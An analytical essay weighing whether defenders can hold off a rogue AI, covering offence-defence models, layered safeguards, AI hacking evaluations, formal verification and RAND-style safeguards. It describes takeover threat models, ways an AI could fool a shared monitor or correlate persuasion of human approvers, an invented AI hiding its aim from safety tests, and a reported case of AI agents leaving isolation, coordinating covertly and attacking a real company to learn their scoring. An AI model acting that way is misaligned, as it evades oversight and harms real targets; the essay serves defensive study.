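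Distance and visibility also favour the defender. According to *Colder Wars*, astronomers could spot something like the Space Shuttle manoeuvring as far away as the asteroid belt. Spacecraft have trouble getting rid of heat, while a planet has oceans for cooling and rock for armour. According to the essay, a network of telescopes linked to a very large laser would beat any plausible fleet, but it might not stop a guided asteroid whose own lasers would only have to hold out until the asteroid hit.

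*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a report from the charity Founders Pledge on asteroids and other small solar system bodies (SSSBs), makes a stronger case for the defence. An attacker has to make an object hit Earth, while a defender only has to make it miss, which is far easier with early warning. Leaving gravity aside, shifting an asteroid by the Earth's radius requires changing its speed by about 2 centimetres per second if defenders act ten years before impact, but about 2.5 metres per second if they act a month before. The report also quotes a RAND analysis which found that an asteroid weapon would take at least months to arrive.

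The podcaster Rob Wiblin, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, similarly argues that a prepared civilisation spread over many moving habitats would be extremely hard to destroy in a war between galaxies. A projectile that crossed 2.5 million light years at 90% of the speed of light would give the defenders up to 250,000 years of warning, and they could push it off course with far less energy than the attacker used to launch it. Lasers would arrive without warning but would miss anything that had moved unpredictably since they were fired. Wiblin adds that humanity lacks this protection because everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

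An attack from deep space therefore looks like one of the less likely ways for a rogue AI to defeat humanity in the near future. But distance doesn't help defenders against an AI that starts in a data centre on Earth.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Geometry determines how many places need guarding, but not who gains when attacker and defender both get more resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built a general model of this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Their model starts with a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Investments could be money, soldiers or hours of work, and success could be the number of soldiers who cross a border or the number of software flaws an attacker can exploit.

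The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given level of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure it with what they call the ratio-for-success:

*R*(*D*) = *D* ÷ (the smallest *A* that gives the attacker the chosen level of success)

A higher ratio means an easier attack. If the defender has spent $10 million and the attacker needs $2 million to succeed, the ratio is 5. The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, is how well the attacker does as both budgets grow in a fixed proportion.

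The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. Some earlier writers had treated it as constant, so that if $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the counterexample of a border wall. A wall along half the border achieves little because the attacker can go round it, so a wall twice as long is much more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany exploited such a gap in the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France had built along part of its eastern border but had not extended along the Belgian one, partly because of the cost.

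### Soldiers and software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model has *N* points where an attacker might cross the border. At most *M* troops can be useful at any one point. To break through, the attackers need more than *B* times as many troops there as the defenders. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers send *M* troops to as many points as they can. At each point, the force that gets through is the number of attackers minus *B* times the number of defenders, or zero if that is negative.

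They illustrate the model with ten points and *B* = 2, measuring troops in units of the most that can fit at one point. With armies of equal size, it gives these results:

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

At first, larger armies help the attacker, who can concentrate troops where the defenders are thin. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. As the armies keep growing, the defenders start to fill the border, and at five units each they can hold every point against the largest force that fits there. This is saturation, the level of defensive spending that covers nearly every point of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could get in or do harm.

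The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the early stage. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops over many possible beaches. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended all the likely sites more easily.

The software model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. A system has *N* flaws, and both sides search for them at random. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the defenders fix everything they find. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days. For a system with 100 flaws, where success means having one zero-day, the results are:

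| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker making the same effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero-day | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | No effort is enough | 0 |

The pattern is the same as for soldiers, but the defence wins only once it has found almost every flaw. Against an attacker that works equally hard, defenders who have found 90 of the 100 flaws face as many zero-days as those who have found only 10. Even if both sides have found 99, the attacker has a 99% chance of having found the one the defenders missed. Against an attacker with a fixed budget, the defenders gain from every flaw they fix, because each fix raises the effort needed to find a zero-day.

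In the model, each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that the flaws found by automated tools might overlap more than those found by human experts, which would help the defence.

They also assume that no new flaws appear during the contest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise treats the number of flaws as finite, but only for a fixed system, and companies constantly change their software. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue that new ones join while defenders work through the old. In one illustration, AI makes flaws appear four times as fast and speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, and the typical size of the queue doesn't change. If only the attackers use AI, the queue grows substantially. So equal progress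 on both sides might never lead to saturation if AI also speeds up the production of flawed software.

Defenders also need to patch flaws quickly, not just find them quickly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that attract more attackers as word spreads. The expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attackers arrive slowly enough, and that limit depends on the lower of the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare capacity to patch them. A company that finds flaws in minutes but takes months to install the fixes would gain little from searching faster.

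### Why missiles don't fit the pattern and drones might

Soldiers and software flaws are special cases of a more general model, in which an attack surface consists of separate routes and each side covers some of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee that growth will help the attacker first and the defender later:

- A defender who fully covers a route stops nearly every attack along it.
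- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to cover at least one route much better than the defender does.
- The whole attack fails if it fails on every route, and has some success if it succeeds on one.

They doubt that a missile defender can ever cover every route. Their example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. As in Wilkening's model, each missile's chance of getting through depends on how many interceptors the defender fires at it. If both sides double their numbers, that chance stays the same, so twice as many missiles get through.

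To avoid this, the ship would have to surround itself with something like a wall of interceptors, which would obstruct and destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect more missiles on both sides to favour the attacker at every level.

Defensive drones may do better. A drone can hover in one place, coordinate closely with its neighbours and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might close off the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Even if this works, bigger swarms would favour attackers at first.

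The model covers growth in weapons that already exist. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe warn that the effects of new kinds of weapon are much harder to predict. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made attacks far more difficult.

For the same reason, the model suits attacker (b), the huge population of human-level copies, better than attacker (c), the true superintelligence. Copies that searched for familiar kinds of software flaw would intensify a contest people already understand. But if a superintelligence invented a new kind of weapon, it would open routes of attack that the defenders had never listed, and they can't cover every route without knowing what the routes are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found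 that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods of cyberattack.

### One weak point or twenty steps

A common argument against relying on defence is that the defender has to secure everything because the attacker needs to succeed only once. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, calls this the "many-to-one" problem. If a system has *n* points and each has an independent chance *q* of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% with 1,000 points and more than 99.99% with 10,000. To bring it down to 1% with 1,000 points, the defenders would have to make each point about 100 times less likely to be open.

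The usual reply is that after getting in, a rogue AI might also have to copy itself, obtain money, recruit helpers and build weapons, and the defenders could catch it at any stage. If a plan has 20 steps and each carries an independent 10% chance of detection, the attacker has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of completing them all undetected.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that computer attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for the attackers' advantage is that they need to succeed only once, and one for the defenders' is that attackers have to get through every defence. Lohn concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

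The counting formula applies when one opening is enough to do the harm and the attacker can either try every point or tell which one is open. If defenders catch the attacker after ten random tries, its chance of finding an opening among those 1,000 points falls from 63% to about 1%.

The formula for steps applies when the attack needs many steps, when a single detection lets the defenders stop it in time, and when the attacker can't start again. An attacker with five independent attempts at the 20-step plan has about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, although the defenders would probably be more alert after the first failure. The chances of detection at each step also have to be independent. If one monitoring program watches all 20 steps and the AI has a 90% chance of knowing how to fool it, the attack's chance of success is close to 90%.

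Many attacks would combine the two. An attacker that must find one opening among the 1,000 points and then complete the 20 steps undetected succeeds about 8% of the time. A more intelligent attacker could improve its chances at both stages by searching more points and by making a shorter or quieter plan. With five steps instead of 20, its chance of avoiding detection rises from 12% to 59%. With 20 steps but only a 1% chance of detection at each, that chance is 82%. Nobody knows the right values for a superintelligence, so these formulas are more useful for identifying what a claim about defence assumes than for estimating the risk.

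### Layers of defence and the weakest domain

The Existential Risk Observatory's "single domain theorem" is a more demanding form of the many-to-one problem. If the attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking, persuasion or biology, and winning there is enough for a takeover, strong defences in all the other domains don't help. This is true almost by definition, but people can reasonably dispute whether any such domain exists. The Observatory imagines an AI that persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. It also considers an extremely deadly bioweapon a plausible candidate.

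The main counterargument is that defences can be layered. Supporters compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together reduce the risk substantially. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if layers fail independently, an attack's chance of success is the product of each layer's chance of missing it.

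*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much combining safeguards could reduce risk. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%. The true risk could easily lie between these extremes. A 1% chance of an event that disables all ten at once would put the total risk at about 1%, a hundred million times the risk with independent safeguards.

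Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions in which they might fail, including a sudden jump in AI abilities and companies' unwillingness to accept the cost of safety. They tentatively concluded that many techniques share the same weaknesses, though some differ enough to be worth combining.

AI layers may be especially alike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI writes, another defends and a third tests. If all three come from similar models, the second and third tend to miss the flaws that the first tends to make. The paper also cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Similarity between layers weakens the defence, although similarity between attacker and defender can help it, since both find the same software flaws.

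The single-domain argument and the case for layers are compatible. An attacker has to get through every layer in a domain but needs to succeed in only one domain. If there are five domains, each with four independent layers that fail 10% of the time, the chance of failure is 0.01% in each domain and about 0.05% overall. If one of the five has only a single layer, the overall risk rises to about 10%, and adding layers to the other four hardly changes it. Defenders therefore need to find the least protected domain and spend their next dollar there.

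An intelligent attacker would look for the same domain. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that there are many offence-defence balances, which vary with the opponents, their aims and the terrain. In one of its examples, a country builds impenetrable walls to stop an invasion. A neighbour with secret germ weapons had held back for fear that the disease would spread to its own people. The walls make that less likely, so the neighbour has less to fear from attacking.

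Attackers can also choose their path through the layers, whereas the Swiss cheese model comes from the study of accidents, in which the holes line up by chance. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warned that layered defence is unlikely to be enough on its own because it concentrates on preventing accidents. In an invented example from the Existential Risk Observatory, an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests while hiding its real aim, but other layers detect suspicious patterns on the network and people shut it down. The example shows how layers could work, but only if an AI that can fool the tests cannot also fool the monitors.

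### Does technology often shift the balance?

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues from history that new technology has rarely given attackers a lasting advantage, so perhaps AI won't either. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs.

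Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that nearly every attacker also has to defend. An army that conquers land has to hold it, and hackers need to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes attackers more vulnerable. A follow-up essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, adds that defenders spend more when more is at stake. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay for any protection that cost less than the carrier.

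Others read history differently. A 2021 article from the US National Defense University Press describes a balance between offence and defence that has shifted constantly, for social, economic and political reasons as well as technical ones. Readers of Tabarrok's post pointed out that castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Strong defences can produce long wars with many deaths, as in 1914–18. The political scientist James Fearon's draft paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) suggested that an advantage for attackers might make cautious leaders less willing to start a war, because the outcome would be less certain. A low death rate could therefore occur under either kind of balance.

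O'Keefe also argues that the worst wars have become deadlier. Conflicts that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterwards. A commenter replied that earlier wars may have been just as destructive for the countries involved, and that the change came from more of the world fighting at the same time.

O'Keefe's other two objections matter more for rogue AI. The first is that an enemy can destroy a society during a brief period of advantage, whatever the long-run average, and history has many examples of this. The second is that an AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. O'Keefe gives the crude example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable, which would threaten every human but might hardly affect the AI if it no longer needed people to maintain it.

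Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to doubt that criminals or terrorists with better AI will bring down society, since their victims will have similar tools and will usually have time to respond. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because all the conflicts in the record were between humans, who depended on the same air, food and cities as their enemies and could copy their weapons after seeing them used.

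## Making computer systems hard to break into

A rogue AI that starts with no money or hardware would probably begin by breaking into computers, where it could run and find things to steal. Defenders can make this harder in three ways. They can find and fix software flaws one at a time, prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, or rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply to every attacker.

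Suppose a hospital's records program has a flaw that lets strangers read patients' files. A patch fixes that flaw once somebody has found it. A proof shows that the program has no flaw of that kind anywhere. If the hospital moves the records to a computer with no network connection, a stranger has to get into the building to read them, whatever flaws the program has.

### The race to patch

A patch protects a machine only after somebody has found the flaw, written a fix and installed it. Meanwhile, attackers look for the same flaw and work out how to exploit it. Publishing the patch also helps them, because they can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed.

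Suppose a developer publishes a patch, attackers need one day after that to build an attack, and a hospital installs the patch after 30 days. The hospital is exposed for 29 days. If AI helps the developer write the patch in an hour instead of a week, the hospital is still exposed for those 29 days. If AI also lets the attackers build their attack in an hour, the hospital is exposed for almost 30 days.

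Installing a patch is often the slowest step, for reasons that better AI only partly removes. A hospital can't restart its scanners while doctors are using them. It has to check that the patch doesn't break other programs, it may not have a full list of its machines, and the makers of the oldest ones may no longer issue patches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that even state-linked hackers often use flaws that already have patches, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

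AI is also increasing the number of patches. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. If the fixes came out evenly, an operator who installed them all on the last day of the month would have had about 500 published flaws unpatched on an average day. Most machines use only part of the kernel, so fewer of those flaws would matter, but patching once a month is much riskier than it was when there were 20 fixes a month.

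Three security specialists quoted by CyberScoop wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working attack is shrinking towards zero. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and to connect less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Connecting less also helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

### What AI attackers can do

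The best recent evidence about AI attackers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 it reported on tests using The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated company network with a deliberately planted way in. A full takeover required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

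AISI then spent five months building a network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

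The models began on a machine with network access but no login details, and were told only to gain control of the Windows computers in the fictional company's research division. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

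AISI listed several reasons to be cautious about the result. It had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop the public from hacking with these models. A Windows feature that protects passwords was also off, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services or real users, and its software didn't have the latest patches.

A mistake in setting up the network also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which AISI had not intended. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have partial access, but is weaker evidence of whether they could gain that access. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

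The most important omission was a team of people or AIs to watch for intruders and respond. Zero Energy had only automatic security software. Suppose a security team had an independent 10% chance of noticing the attack in each hour. GPT-6 Astra would then have about a 1% chance of finishing a median run unnoticed, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra would have had a 57% chance in its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows how much an attacker gains by being faster, even if it is no stealthier.

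AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed, since larger budgets or better supporting software might improve their results. Tests by the security company Irregular give some idea of the models' limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges involving real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones, and none of those rated "Elite". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy and hard challenges.

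In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

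In a report, the consultancy Booz Allen counts the break-in as the first time a model completed every stage of a real-world attack, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The incident shows that AIs can attack a real target without anyone asking them to. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because the agents were apparently pursuing a much smaller goal.

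### What good practice still stops

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but said that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using known weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs. These might once have gone unnoticed for years, but AI helped the attackers find them in minutes.

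This is compatible with the Zero Energy result because the two concern different attackers. The NCSC was describing criminals and state-sponsored groups, many using cheap AI models that anyone can download, who can choose from many badly protected targets. AISI gave some of the strongest models one well-protected target and told them to break in. The NCSC's sample also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Today's attack tools are easy to detect, but the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier.

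Good security practice is therefore useful against attacker (a), the single escaped system, which would also look for easy targets. It wouldn't be enough against an attacker that can do original security research on any system it chooses.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to search a test copy of its own research platform for flaws, and it found and fixed a mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A British government project found hundreds of possible weaknesses in government networks, some of them critical.

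### Lohn's two lists

These are the full lists of advantages that Lohn collected. The columns are separate lists, so the rows don't form pairs.

| Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
|---|---|
| They decide how the network is built | They need only one success |
| They can limit damage and recover | They choose when to strike |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose whom to strike |
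| They can install powerful computers on site | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders need reliable systems |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacking risks escalation | Defences have systematic weaknesses, which recur across many systems |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defences have systemic weaknesses, which come from how systems depend on one another |

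Control over the network may be the defenders' greatest advantage. They can remove connections, delay suspicious actions until a person approves them, and keep some systems, such as nuclear launch controls, offline. They can also run a large AI on their own machines to search a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder that tried to do the same on those machines, or to copy the software out, would risk detection. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, which an attacker can download and study elsewhere.

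Lohn also describes how AI could help the weakest defenders. Large companies can afford experts to configure their systems, but most organisations can't. If expert-level AI became widely available, a small clinic could be as well protected as a bank, and perhaps better, because it has fewer systems to protect. But replacing staff with AI could also make an organisation more fragile, by giving attackers more to hack and leaving people less able to take over. For example, an attacker can't hack a nurse who writes prescriptions by hand, and a passenger can't steer a driverless car that has no steering wheel.

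Several of these advantages would shrink against a rogue AI. Hundreds of millions of copies could outnumber the defenders. An AI already fighting humanity would have less reason to fear escalation or care about legitimacy. If it also ran the hospital's network before it went rogue, it would have helped design that network. But it would still need time and have to get through every layer between it and its target.

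### Proving that a flaw is absent

Developers usually look for flaws by testing, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A program that reads eight bytes of data, enough for eight letters, has 2^64 possible inputs. Trying all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Formal verification avoids this by reasoning about every input at once. Suppose a program stores a patient's name in a space that holds 20 letters. If it copies a longer name without checking the length, the extra letters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may let an attacker take control. If the program always stops after the twentieth letter, a few lines of logic show that no name can overflow the space, so the developer doesn't have to try any names.

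Real programs need far longer proofs, so until recently they were impractical for most developers. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs.

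The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it large numbers of varied inputs. The team automatically turned the existing tests into mathematical statements, and Claude then had to prove that the test programs wouldn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. All the proofs together came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

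A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before, so nobody has to read those lines or trust Claude's reasoning. People can safely use even a proof from an AI that may be misaligned, provided that the checker is sound and the statement is the one they wanted to prove. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of flaws that the earlier tests had missed, because it could not prove that a faulty program was safe.

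Proofs help defenders more than faster patching does. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain a decisive advantage only after finding nearly every flaw. A proof rules out every flaw of one kind, including those neither side has found. If a server has 100 exploitable flaws and 70 are memory errors like the overflowing name, a complete proof of memory safety leaves the attacker with 30, however hard it searches. That is a large improvement, but the attacker needs only one flaw to break in.

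The 123 proofs also leave a good deal out:

- They cover test programs that use each library, and don't cover every other program that might use it differently.
- They cover programs that do one thing at a time. Programs that do several things at once can fail in other ways.
- They cover code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most servers and personal computers use other kinds.
- They assume that the chip behaves as its mathematical description says.

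Some of these gaps are closing. The security firms Zellic and V12 have published the first proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on the x86 chips common in servers and personal computers, as Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. They worked from the finished machine code, so they didn't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

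The harder problem is knowing what to prove. A program that controls the lock on a drug cabinet could be proved never to crash and still open the cabinet for everybody. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. In one case Claude did prove a fuller statement, that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, but most software has no such standard. Even a perfect lock program can't keep the AI out if a staff member gives it a valid key.

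### Limits that even a superintelligence faces

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that limits on computation, information and physical action can support reliable safeguards even against a superintelligence. They think defence can make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice, giving people time to respond, but they don't claim it can be perfect.

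Security engineers divide a safeguard into four parts. The "primitive" is the basic fact it relies on, which for a bank vault might be that a saw can't cut the steel. The "protocol" is the way the pieces work together, such as a door that needs two keys. "Practices" are the habits that keep people using it properly, such as not leaving both keys in the same drawer. The "threat model" describes what the burglar can do. A vault that resists saws may not resist explosives, so a claim that something is secure means little without a threat model.

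In their main example, Alice wants to send Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. As they assume more and more powerful versions of AIvan, Alice and Bob add protection:

1. AIvan can find keys stored on a connected computer, so Alice and Bob move the keys offline.
2. It might pick up faint radio signals from their equipment, so they put the equipment in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such signals.
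3. It might have a quantum computer, which could break some common kinds of encryption, so they switch to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist one.
4. It might discover mathematics or physics unknown to humans, so they use a one-time pad, a code whose secrecy doesn't depend on how hard it is to compute anything.

Ordinary encryption relies on attacks taking too long to be practical. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and an attacker that tried 10^30 of them every second would need more than 10^39 years to try them all. But this calculation covers only guessing, so it doesn't rule out a faster method.

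### How the one-time pad works

To use a one-time pad, Alice and Bob first meet and share a list of random numbers between 0 and 25. Alice then moves each letter of her message forward through the alphabet by the next number on the list, going back to A after Z. If the message is STOP and the numbers are 7, 2, 21 and 10, she sends ZVJZ. Bob moves the letters back by the same amounts and reads STOP.

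AIvan sees only ZVJZ. It could try every possible list of four numbers, but one list (20, 13, 18 and 21) turns ZVJZ into FIRE, and others turn it into every other four-letter message. All 456,976 lists were equally likely, so ZVJZ gives AIvan no reason to prefer STOP to FIRE. It learns only the message's length. In symbols, if *M* is the message and *C* is what AIvan intercepts, then P(*M* | *C*) = P(*M*).

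This holds only if the numbers are truly random and secret, there are as many of them as letters, and Alice never reuses them. If she used the same list for two messages, AIvan could subtract one encrypted message from the other. The numbers would cancel, leaving the difference between the two original messages, which is often enough to work out both.

Secrecy also doesn't stop AIvan from changing the message. If it guesses that Alice wrote STOP, it can replace ZVJZ with MKMO, which Bob would decode as FIRE. Alice can prevent this by adding a short tag that Bob uses to check whether the message was changed. Like the pad, some tags don't rely on any problem being hard to solve, but they use up more of the shared random numbers.

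### Requiring several people to agree

AIvan might persuade Bob to reveal the message instead of trying to break the code. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail and that each attempt risks exposing the attacker. Defenders can increase both risks by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action.

If AIvan needs to persuade five people and has a 10% chance with each, its chance of persuading them all is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If each person who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting the approach, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the five will report it. A more persuasive AI, with a 50% chance of persuading each person, would persuade all five about 3% of the time.

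These figures assume that persuading one person doesn't make it easier to persuade the others. An AI could break that assumption by forging an order from their boss or by changing what all five see on their screens. Defenders can reduce this risk by choosing people who work for different organisations, use different equipment and check the request for themselves.

Needing all five people also causes delays when one is ill. A secret-sharing scheme solves this by splitting a key into, say, eight parts, any five of which can recover it. In the simplest version, any two parts are enough. Each person gets one point on a straight line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine the line, but a line through just one of them could cross the axis at any height, so a single point reveals nothing about the key. A version that requires five people uses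 a more complicated curve.

The flexibility makes the system somewhat less secure. If AIvan can approach all eight people and has a 10% chance of succeeding with each, independently of the others, it gets at least five parts about once in 2,300 attempts. That is more than 40 times as often as when it needs five particular people.

### Barten's objections

Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, finds this work on human approvers more convincing than the rest of the RAND proposal. He points out that people have already defeated many of the safeguards it recommends. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment controlled by computers with no internet connection. Faraday cages and encryption don't help if the attacker manipulates an insider, and restricting how much data an AI can send may not help if it needs to send very little. He argues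 that if humans can defeat these safeguards, nobody should assume the same safeguards will stop a superintelligence.

Stuxnet is good evidence that disconnecting a computer from the network doesn't fully protect it, though disconnecting it may still make an attack slower and more expensive. But RAND's report also suggested that many existing safeguards might keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI, and the examples count against that.

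Barten's second objection is that RAND's proposal for experts to test and reassess safeguards repeatedly could take years. If AI improved from human level to far beyond it within months, defenders might still be securing their systems against the previous version. This objection has some force even if experts can design safeguards quickly, because people are slow to install patches.

His third objection is that a real society has far more to protect than Alice and Bob's single message, including power stations, water supplies, weapons and millions of vehicles. An AI might need to kill only 1% of the population to frighten everyone else into obeying it. Barten doubts that people could put enough layers of human approval around everything it might use. He also argues that encryption would do nothing against a weapon based on new science, and that governments are unlikely to pay for all this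 while few of their leaders take the danger seriously.

Barten still wants the research to continue, because safeguards at the target would work against anyone's AI. A well-protected water plant is harder to attack, whether the attacker is a rogue AI or a terrorist who has removed the safety training from a model. Aligning one company's model wouldn't stop a terrorist from using another company's. He would worry less if governments reduced the number of people with access to dangerous weapons and required more people to approve their use.

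### What late 2026 changed

Part of the RAND hypothesis assumes that some problems would take any computer too long to solve. For most of the problems that matter to encryption, nobody has proved this. In late 2026, AI systems gave defenders new reasons to be careful about assuming it.

One such assumption concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of rules, each about three of them, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^*n* attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best method would need at least about 2^(*cn*) steps for the hardest puzzles, where *c* is some fixed number above zero.

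On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The "2^o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough *n* the algorithm is faster than 2^(*cn*) for any fixed positive *c*.

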